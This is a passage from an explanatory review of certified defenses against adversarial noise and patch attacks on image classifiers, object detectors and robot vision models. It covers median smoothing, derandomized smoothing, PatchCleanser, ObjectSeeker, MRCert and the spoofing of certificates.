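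Certified recall is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the number of real objects. Certified precision is the number of certifiably correct boxes divided by the most boxes the detector could output under any allowed attack. Chiang and colleagues use these two figures at five score thresholds to compute certified average precision (AP), a lower bound on AP under attack.

### Results on MS-COCO

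Without smoothing, YOLOv3 had an AP of 48.66% on 5,000 COCO images. The best smoothed version had an AP of about 32% on clean images and a certified AP of about 4.2%. The table shows the effects of binning and denoising, with boxes sorted by position throughout.

| Binning | AP, denoised | Certified AP, denoised | AP, no denoiser | Certified AP, no denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.51% | 1.24% | 5.85% | 0.14% |
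| Label | 29.75% | 3.32% | 8.58% | 0.32% |
| Location | 28.90% | 2.67% | 8.03% | 0.32% |
| Both | 32.04% | 4.18% | 9.49% | 0.44% |

Denoising matters most, because without it the detector is nearly useless even on clean images. Binning more than triples the certified AP, which suggests that much of the loss comes from lining up the boxes rather than from the lemma. Chiang and colleagues propose learning a better conversion as future work.

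The 4.2% understates how well the certificates protect real objects. At the highest score threshold, the smoothed detector finds 20.9% of objects and certified recall is 11.4%, so more than half of the objects it finds come with a guarantee. Precision falls much further, from 91.9% to a certified 29.7%, because the denominator of certified precision counts every slot that an attack might fill with a false box. In a smaller test on 500 images, raising the attack limit from 0.10 to 0.50 cut certified precision from 63.1% to 15.8% but only halved certified recall, from 13.5% to 6.8%.

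The attack limit is also small for images of this size. A 416×416 colour image has about 519,000 pixel values, and in an ordinary image file, a limit of 0.36 lets an attacker change about 8,400 of them by one step out of 255.

Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN are slower than YOLOv3 and had slightly higher AP before smoothing, but their certified AP was lower, at only 1.67% and 1.54%. Their clean AP after smoothing was 30.5% and 29.9%, close to YOLOv3's. The paper calls this surprising and doesn't explain it. Since their medians are about as accurate as YOLOv3's, the likely reason is that their outputs vary more from one noisy copy of an image to the next.

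A detector that normally handles 30 images a second would need more than a minute to run 2,000 times on one image. Unlike with interval bounds, prediction is slow as well as certification, because the proof covers the smoothed detector and not the original. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification of classifiers by nearly a factor of ten by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear version of the model. With the same speedup, a detector would still need the equivalent of about 200 runs per image.

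### A loose bound or a weak attack

Chiang and colleagues tested how tight the certificates were by attacking the smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), a 2017 method that targets a detector's classification stage. Recall fell by only 1.1%, whereas the gap between ordinary and certified recall is at least nine points at every score threshold. They concluded that the bound is probably quite loose.

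The method makes the certified bounds somewhat loose for three reasons. The 16 extreme boxes allow all four coordinates to reach their worst values together, which a single attack may be unable to cause. The binomial correction widens the percentiles. The lemma also has to allow for the worst function that fits the sampled outputs, regardless of how the real network behaves. Classifiers have a similar gap between certified and observed robustness, which *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to narrow by also using limits on how fast the model's output can change.

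But a weak attack would produce the same 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues ran DAG for only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, while the detector takes its median over 2,000 copies, so the attack probably moved in a poor direction at many steps. DAG also targets only class labels, although moving or suppressing boxes would reduce recall too. The paper doesn't report how far the same attack lowers an undefended YOLOv3 at the same limit, so there is no control.

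DAG can do great damage in other conditions. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) ran it for 100 steps with an attack limit of 1.0, which cut an ordinary SSD detector's AP on KITTI, a set of road scenes, from 79.8 to 20.9. That limit is nearly three times as large, so the result doesn't show what 20 steps would do at 0.36. The 1.1% is weak evidence that the smoothed detector is much more robust than its certificates. The patch paper had broken two defenses by designing attacks specifically for them, and a comparable effort against median smoothing would have been more informative.

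In the public NeurIPS reviews of Chiang and colleagues' submission, one reviewer asked for the success rate of a powerful attack on detectors, ideally one tailored to the defense. The published paper includes a test against the DAG attack but not against a tailored one.

The other objections led to larger changes. The submitted version of Chiang and colleagues' paper used only the first 500 of the 5,000 test images, and one reviewer noted that the differences between sorting methods, at most about 1.2 points, were smaller than the sampling error. The submission also gave no AP or inference speed and tested only one detector. The meta-review recommended acceptance on the assumption that the first three problems would be fixed. The published version uses all 5,000 images for its main results, though its test of different attack limits still uses 500. It also gives AP, states the 2,000-fold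 increase in computation, adds the two R-CNN detectors and corrects a definition that had no valid value for a constant function.

### Later uses of smoothing

Median smoothing handles each coordinate separately, but *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies a whole output at once. It needs only a measure of distance between outputs, such as 1 − IoU for boxes. The method runs the model on noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs, where a ball is everything within a given distance of its centre.

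The guarantee depends on a radius $R$, chosen so that a ball of that radius around the clean answer still contains more than half of the noisy outputs after any allowed attack. The answer on an attacked image is the centre of the smallest ball containing at least half of that image's noisy outputs. This ball's radius cannot exceed $R$, since the first ball already contains enough outputs. Because the first ball holds more than half of the outputs and the second holds at least half, they share at least one, so their centres are at most $2R$ apart. Finding the smallest ball exactly can be intractable, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the lowest median distance to the others, which weakens the guarantee to $3R$.

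Kumar and Goldstein tested this on a face detector with attack limits of up to 0.5. With noise set to half the limit, the median certified overlap between the clean and attacked boxes was at least 80% over 50 images, though some images may have had weaker guarantees. The overlap is measured against the detector's own clean output, which could be wrong, whereas certified AP compares boxes with the ground truth. The test also avoids matching several objects, which had greatly weakened the 2020 method's results. Across their experiments, each certificate took one to three minutes.

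Median smoothing works with any model that outputs a number. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, applied it to models that score image quality, where adding noise to the image damages the quality being measured. At a noise level of 0.5, scores from ordinary median smoothing had almost no correlation with human ratings (−0.04), and a denoiser raised the correlation to 0.63. Adding the noise to the network's internal features instead gave 0.91. This also meant running the large part of the network only once, so a score without a certificate took 33 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds with the denoiser. A score with a certificate still took 6.9 seconds.

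However, this guarantee is weaker than the one it is based on. Shumitskaya and colleagues convert a limit on feature changes into a limit on image changes by treating the network as linear near the image. This is an approximation, so the image limit isn't strictly proved. Noise of 0.5 in the features also isn't equivalent to noise of 0.5 in the pixels, and the comparison doesn't use guarantees of equal size.

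### Verifying the detector itself

Liu and colleagues object that median smoothing certifies a modified detector and leaves the original unprotected, which matters to anyone who can't deploy the smoothed one. Their alternative leaves YOLO unchanged and covers non-maximum suppression, but it shows only that the detector still detects an object under, say, 99% of random perturbations. An attacker looks for the remaining 1%, so the guarantee suits sensor noise better than attacks.

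Interval methods can give a worst-case guarantee for the original network. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, applies them to runway detection during landing. Its method first uses existing verification tools to compute intervals for a box's coordinates, then finds the exact worst IoU, which again lies at one of the 16 corners. Applying interval arithmetic to the IoU formula step by step gives a much looser bound, because the same coordinates appear in both the numerator and the denominator. When every pixel could shift by 0.0004, about a tenth of one level on the 0–255 brightness scale, the exact method certified 97.2% of runway boxes and the step-by-step method certified 25.0%. At 0.0008, the exact method certified 27.8%. These results required a tighter but slower method called CROWN in the first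 stage, where plain IBP certified nothing.

These were small networks that output a single box, tested on 40 images per dataset. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to versions of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. These detectors predict offsets from preset boxes, and IoUCert bounds the IoU directly from the offsets because converting them to corner coordinates first would loosen the bounds. It still handles only one object per image, and verifying each image can take minutes. It was tested on 50 images per dataset and leaves the interactions in non-maximum suppression to future work. The YOLO benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) is even smaller, using a reduced YOLOv2 on 52×52 images.

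Lébé and colleagues describe certified defenses for detectors as "still at an early stage". They like median smoothing because it covers boxes and classes together, but consider 2,000 runs per image impractical where speed matters, and they judge formal verification not yet applicable to large detectors. For L2-bounded attacks and interval verification, the numbers above bear them out. (Certificates against patches, such as ObjectSeeker's, are a separate line of work.)

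Their own detector, LipSSD, limits how much most of its layers can amplify a change in the input. It takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD but no longer to run. On KITTI, under an attack on box positions with a limit of 1.0, its AP was 70.4, compared with 27.5 for the ordinary detector. On clean images, it lost three points on KITTI and 22 on the more varied Pascal VOC. LipSSD offers no certificate, because the layer that predicts box coordinates has no such limit and non-maximum suppression is unchanged.

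## Later patch certificates and the limits of what they promise

Interval bounds track a patch's influence through every layer of a network, and they widen along the way. Later methods instead run an ordinary network many times on partial copies of an image, so that the patch can affect only some of the predictions. Because these methods don't need to bound what happens inside the network, they work with much larger networks.

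### A vote by strips

Derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, shows a classifier one vertical strip of an image at a time and replaces all pixels outside the strip with a value that means "no data". For each strip, the classifier votes for every class that scores above a threshold, or abstains if none does. The class with the most votes becomes the label.

A strip can start at any column, wrapping round the edge of the image if necessary. A patch $m$ pixels wide overlaps $m+s-1$ of the strips of width $s$. At worst, each of those strips stops voting for the leading class and votes for the runner-up instead, which reduces the lead by two. The label is therefore safe if

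$$n_{\text{first}} - n_{\text{second}} > 2(m+s-1)$$

On a 32-pixel image with a 5-pixel patch and 4-pixel strips, the patch touches 8 of the 32 strips, so the lead has to be above 16. If 23 strips vote "dog" and 6 vote "cat", the worst patch leaves "dog" ahead by 15 to 14. With 22 votes to 6, the worst patch produces a tie. The method breaks ties by class order, so a lead of exactly 16 is enough only if that order favours the leader.

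Random Ablation, the earlier defense that classifies an image from scattered pixels, can also certify against patches, but poorly. In Levine and Feizi's example of a 3×3 patch on an 8×8 image, four scattered pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block does so only 25% of the time. There are also few enough strips to classify every one, whereas there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from an MNIST digit. The vote count is therefore exact, and the certificate has no chance of error, unlike one from median smoothing. On CIFAR-10, counting every strip instead of a sample raised certified accuracy by about seven points.

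On CIFAR-10, derandomized smoothing nearly doubled the interval method's certified accuracy against a 5×5 patch, from 30.3% to 57.6%. Its clean accuracy was also much higher, at 83.8%, and training took 2.5 GPU hours instead of 15.4. On MNIST it did worse, with a certified accuracy of 52.4%, compared with the 60.4% Levine and Feizi list for the interval method. Many strips of a digit image are entirely black and give the classifier no information. Without the option to abstain, certified accuracy on MNIST was only about 22%.

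Levine and Feizi also certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against a 42×42 patch, a test for which the interval method had no result. Local Gradient Smoothing had reached about the same accuracy under attack, but without a guarantee.

### Two rounds of masking

The strip method gives the classifier only a small part of the image, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet was just 44.6%. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides a small part of the image and gives the classifier the rest. It works with any image classifier because it uses only the classifier's labels.

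The method uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a 32×32 patch, about 2% of a 224×224 image, 36 masks of 64×64 pixels are enough. In the first round, the classifier labels the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, the method returns that label.

If different masks produce different labels, the method takes each mask that produced a minority label and tries it with every possible second mask. If all the resulting labels match that minority label, the method returns it. If no minority label passes this test, the method returns the majority label.

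The certificate requires only that the classifier label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. Suppose this holds and an attacker adds a patch. One mask hides the whole patch and restores the correct label, so the first round can't produce a unanimous wrong answer. The second round rejects a wrong minority label, because one of the second masks also hides the patch and produces the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch passes the second round, because the pixels it leaves visible are all clean. The method therefore returns the correct label in every case.

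With a Vision Transformer (ViT), a large image classifier, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without the defense. It certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. The gain over earlier methods doesn't depend on the transformer, because PatchCleanser still reached 53.0% certified accuracy with a ResNet, an older type of network.

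The table compares methods on this test. PatchGuard and BagCert (Metzen and Yatsura) both use networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image. The PatchCleanser results are for the ViT on a sample of 5,000 images.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 14 ms |
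| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.8% | 62.2% | 672 ms |

The fast setting uses fewer and larger masks, which hide more of the object and make the certificate harder to obtain. Even with 36 masks, a pair can hide about 16% of the image, and the classifier has to be right under all 666 different pairs to get the certificate. This explains much of the remaining gap between clean and certified accuracy.

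### Keeping objects visible to a detector

Median smoothing protects detectors against faint noise but not against patches. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides a patch guarantee by masking large areas of the image. It draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image and hides each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masked images hides the patch completely, so the deployed defense doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape.

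ObjectSeeker runs the detector on the original image and all 120 masked images. Its output starts with the boxes from the original. It drops a box from a masked image if a box of the same class on the original covers more than 60% of it, then merges the remaining boxes into groups and adds them to the output.

To certify an object, ObjectSeeker checks each allowed patch position for a masked image that hides the patch and in which the detector still finds a box of the right class, with less than 60% of that box outside the object. The attacker can't alter this box. The attacker could make ObjectSeeker drop it by creating a false box on the original image, but the false box would have to cover more than 60% of the dropped box and would therefore overlap the object too. Merging only enlarges a box. In every case, some box of the right class still overlaps the object.

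ObjectSeeker's headline results require only that the overlap is greater than zero, so a box that touched a pedestrian's foot would count. The guarantee also puts no limit on false boxes elsewhere, whereas the certified AP of median smoothing required an IoU above 0.5 and penalised possible false boxes. ObjectSeeker certifies that a patch cannot make an object disappear, which matters most for a car's emergency brake, but it doesn't certify that the detector's output is accurate.

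Xiang and colleagues tested a square patch covering 1% of the image, with detectors set to find 80% of objects on clean images from Pascal VOC and 60% on COCO. With a detector built on the Swin transformer, the shares of all objects that they certified were:

| Patch position | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| Close to the object | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| Over the object | 22.5% | 11.7% |

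The defense reduced clean AP by about one point on each dataset. A patch printed on a shirt, like the invisibility cloak, belongs in the last row, where the certificates are weakest. The 121 detector runs also require a lot of computation, although Xiang and colleagues report that the method can process 25 images a second with eight GPUs and further optimisation.

### Warnings and robot actions

Some defenses guarantee a warning when a patch has produced a wrong label, but they don't recover the correct one. This weaker guarantee is easier to prove. These defenses usually warn if any masked copy of an image gets a different label from the image itself, and they certify a clean image only if every masked copy gets the correct label.

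HiCert, introduced in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), relaxes the second requirement. It allows some masked copies to get the wrong label as long as the classifier's confidence in that label is below a threshold, and it also warns when confidence is below that threshold. The proof again relies on the mask that hides the patch, since that masked copy is the same before and after the attack. The system warns whether the copy's label is correct or wrong, because a correct label conflicts with the attacked image's wrong label and a wrong label has low confidence.

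On ImageNet with a 2% patch, HiCert reduced the gap between clean and certified accuracy from a previous best of 9.1 points to 0.1. This result can't be compared directly with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because an attacker can still stop HiCert from giving a usable answer by making it warn every time. A high certified accuracy also means little without the false alarm rate, because HiCert with its threshold set to the maximum would certify every image by warning about all of them.

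*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extends masking to robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. Because movements are continuous numbers, two masked images almost never produce exactly the same output, so PatchCleanser's test for agreement doesn't apply.

CertVLA lets the movements computed under different masks differ within a tolerance, instead of requiring them to agree. It first measures how much each pair of masks normally changes the robot's movements without an attack. During a task, it accepts the movements computed under one mask only if adding any second mask changes them by no more than the tolerance. One of those second masks hides the patch, so the accepted movements are close to what the model would have chosen from a clean image with the same two areas hidden. A task gets a certificate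 only if every decision in it passes this check.

The certificate alone doesn't guarantee that the robot completes the task. Lu and colleagues must also assume that the model would succeed under double masking. The threat model also limits the patch's size in pixels in every protected camera view. A sticker takes up more of the wrist camera's view as the gripper approaches it, so its printed size isn't enough to determine whether the guarantee applies.

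### Spoofed certificates

In *Breaking Certified Defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) attacked classifiers that issue a certificate with each label, including randomized smoothing and a defense trained with interval-type bounds. They made changes to images that were much larger in norm than the certified limit but smooth enough to look natural, somewhat like a change in lighting or colour. They also chose the changes so that the altered image lay deep inside the wrong class, where a classifier gives strong certificates.

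The classifiers mislabelled these images and certified the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier gave the altered images larger certified limits, on average, than ordinary images. Ghiasi and colleagues concluded that certificates can be mathematically sound and still be a poor guide to whether a label is correct or an image has been tampered with. They didn't claim to have found an error in the proofs.

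Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) criticize certification more broadly in a position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. They describe a paradox of "detection without distinction", in which a certification scheme can detect that differently labelled images lie near an input but can't tell whether the input is the original or the attacked version. They also argue that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing between schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to trust a system more than they should.

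Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, give a good reply to part of this, which they credit to Yatsura and colleagues (2023). Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a clean image $x$ to produce $x'$. Restoring the original pixels is also a change within one patch of the same size, so $x$ is one of the images an attacker could make from $x'$. If the system certifies $x'$ against every patch of that size, $x$ must get the same label, so the attack did not change the label. The argument also works for L2-bounded attacks, since the distance from $x$ to $x'$ is the same in both directions. To spoof a certificate, an attacker has to go outside the threat model, as Ghiasi and colleagues did.

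The strip vote shows how far a patch must exceed the assumed width to spoof a certificate. If all 32 strips of the earlier 32-pixel image vote for the correct class, a patch 14 pixels wide can, in the worst case, control 17 strips and change the label. The wrong class then leads by only two votes and gets no certificate. It needs a lead of more than 16 to be certified, which even in the worst case takes a patch about 22 pixels wide, more than four times the assumed width. Images where the correct class has a smaller lead are easier to spoof.

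The reply requires a certificate for the image that arrives, which PatchCleanser doesn't provide. Its certification procedure needs the true label, so Xiang and colleagues use it on test sets to estimate how often the defense will hold, and they promise nothing about individual images in use. Replacing the true label with the classifier's own answer doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a clean image passes this modified test, a patched copy that fools the underlying classifier must fail it, because the mask that hides the patch restores the clean label and breaks the agreement the test requires. The defense may still return the correct label for the patched copy, but it can't certify that label.

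MRCert fixes this by checking combinations of up to four masks. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the attacked images that had fooled the underlying classifier. PatchCURE, a more recent relative of PatchCleanser, certified none of them. Zhou and colleagues also found that MRCert guaranteed the correct label and a certificate for every possible patched copy of 38.7% of clean images with 16-pixel patches and 15.6% with 32-pixel patches, compared with 30.5% and 12.1% for the best smoothing method they tested. The tradeoff is that MRCert certified fewer of the clean images themselves, 39.5% against 32-pixel patches compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

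### Larger patches, more patches and wrong labels

All these guarantees depend on correct assumptions about the attack. PatchCleanser loses some certified accuracy if the patch size is overestimated, but its proof no longer applies if the size is underestimated. ObjectSeeker can run without an estimate, but its certificates still apply to particular patch sizes and positions.

Several patches are harder to certify against than one, even when they cover the same total area. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. Neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing method in the MRCert comparison could certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels or larger. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises a similar objection to derandomized smoothing in medical imaging, where artefacts may be irregular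 and spread over several regions. The difficulty is the number and shape of the artefacts, since the strip method covers every position of a single patch.

The reply to spoofing also doesn't cover labels that were wrong from the start. It proves that an attacked image gets the same label as the clean one, so if the classifier mistakes a clean image of a wolf for a dog, the certificate protects "dog". Levine and Feizi warned in 2020 that "a guarantee of robustness is not a guarantee of correctness". Certified accuracy hides the problem because it counts only correct labels, and nobody can check whether a new image's label is correct. MRCert's clean accuracy on ImageNet is about 81%, so nearly one clean image in five gets a wrong label, and some of those labels may be certified.

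HiCert can guarantee a warning for some images that the classifier already gets wrong, and for their harmful patched versions. The older rule made this almost impossible because it requires every masked copy to get the true label. Zhou and colleagues found that only one of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images met that requirement.
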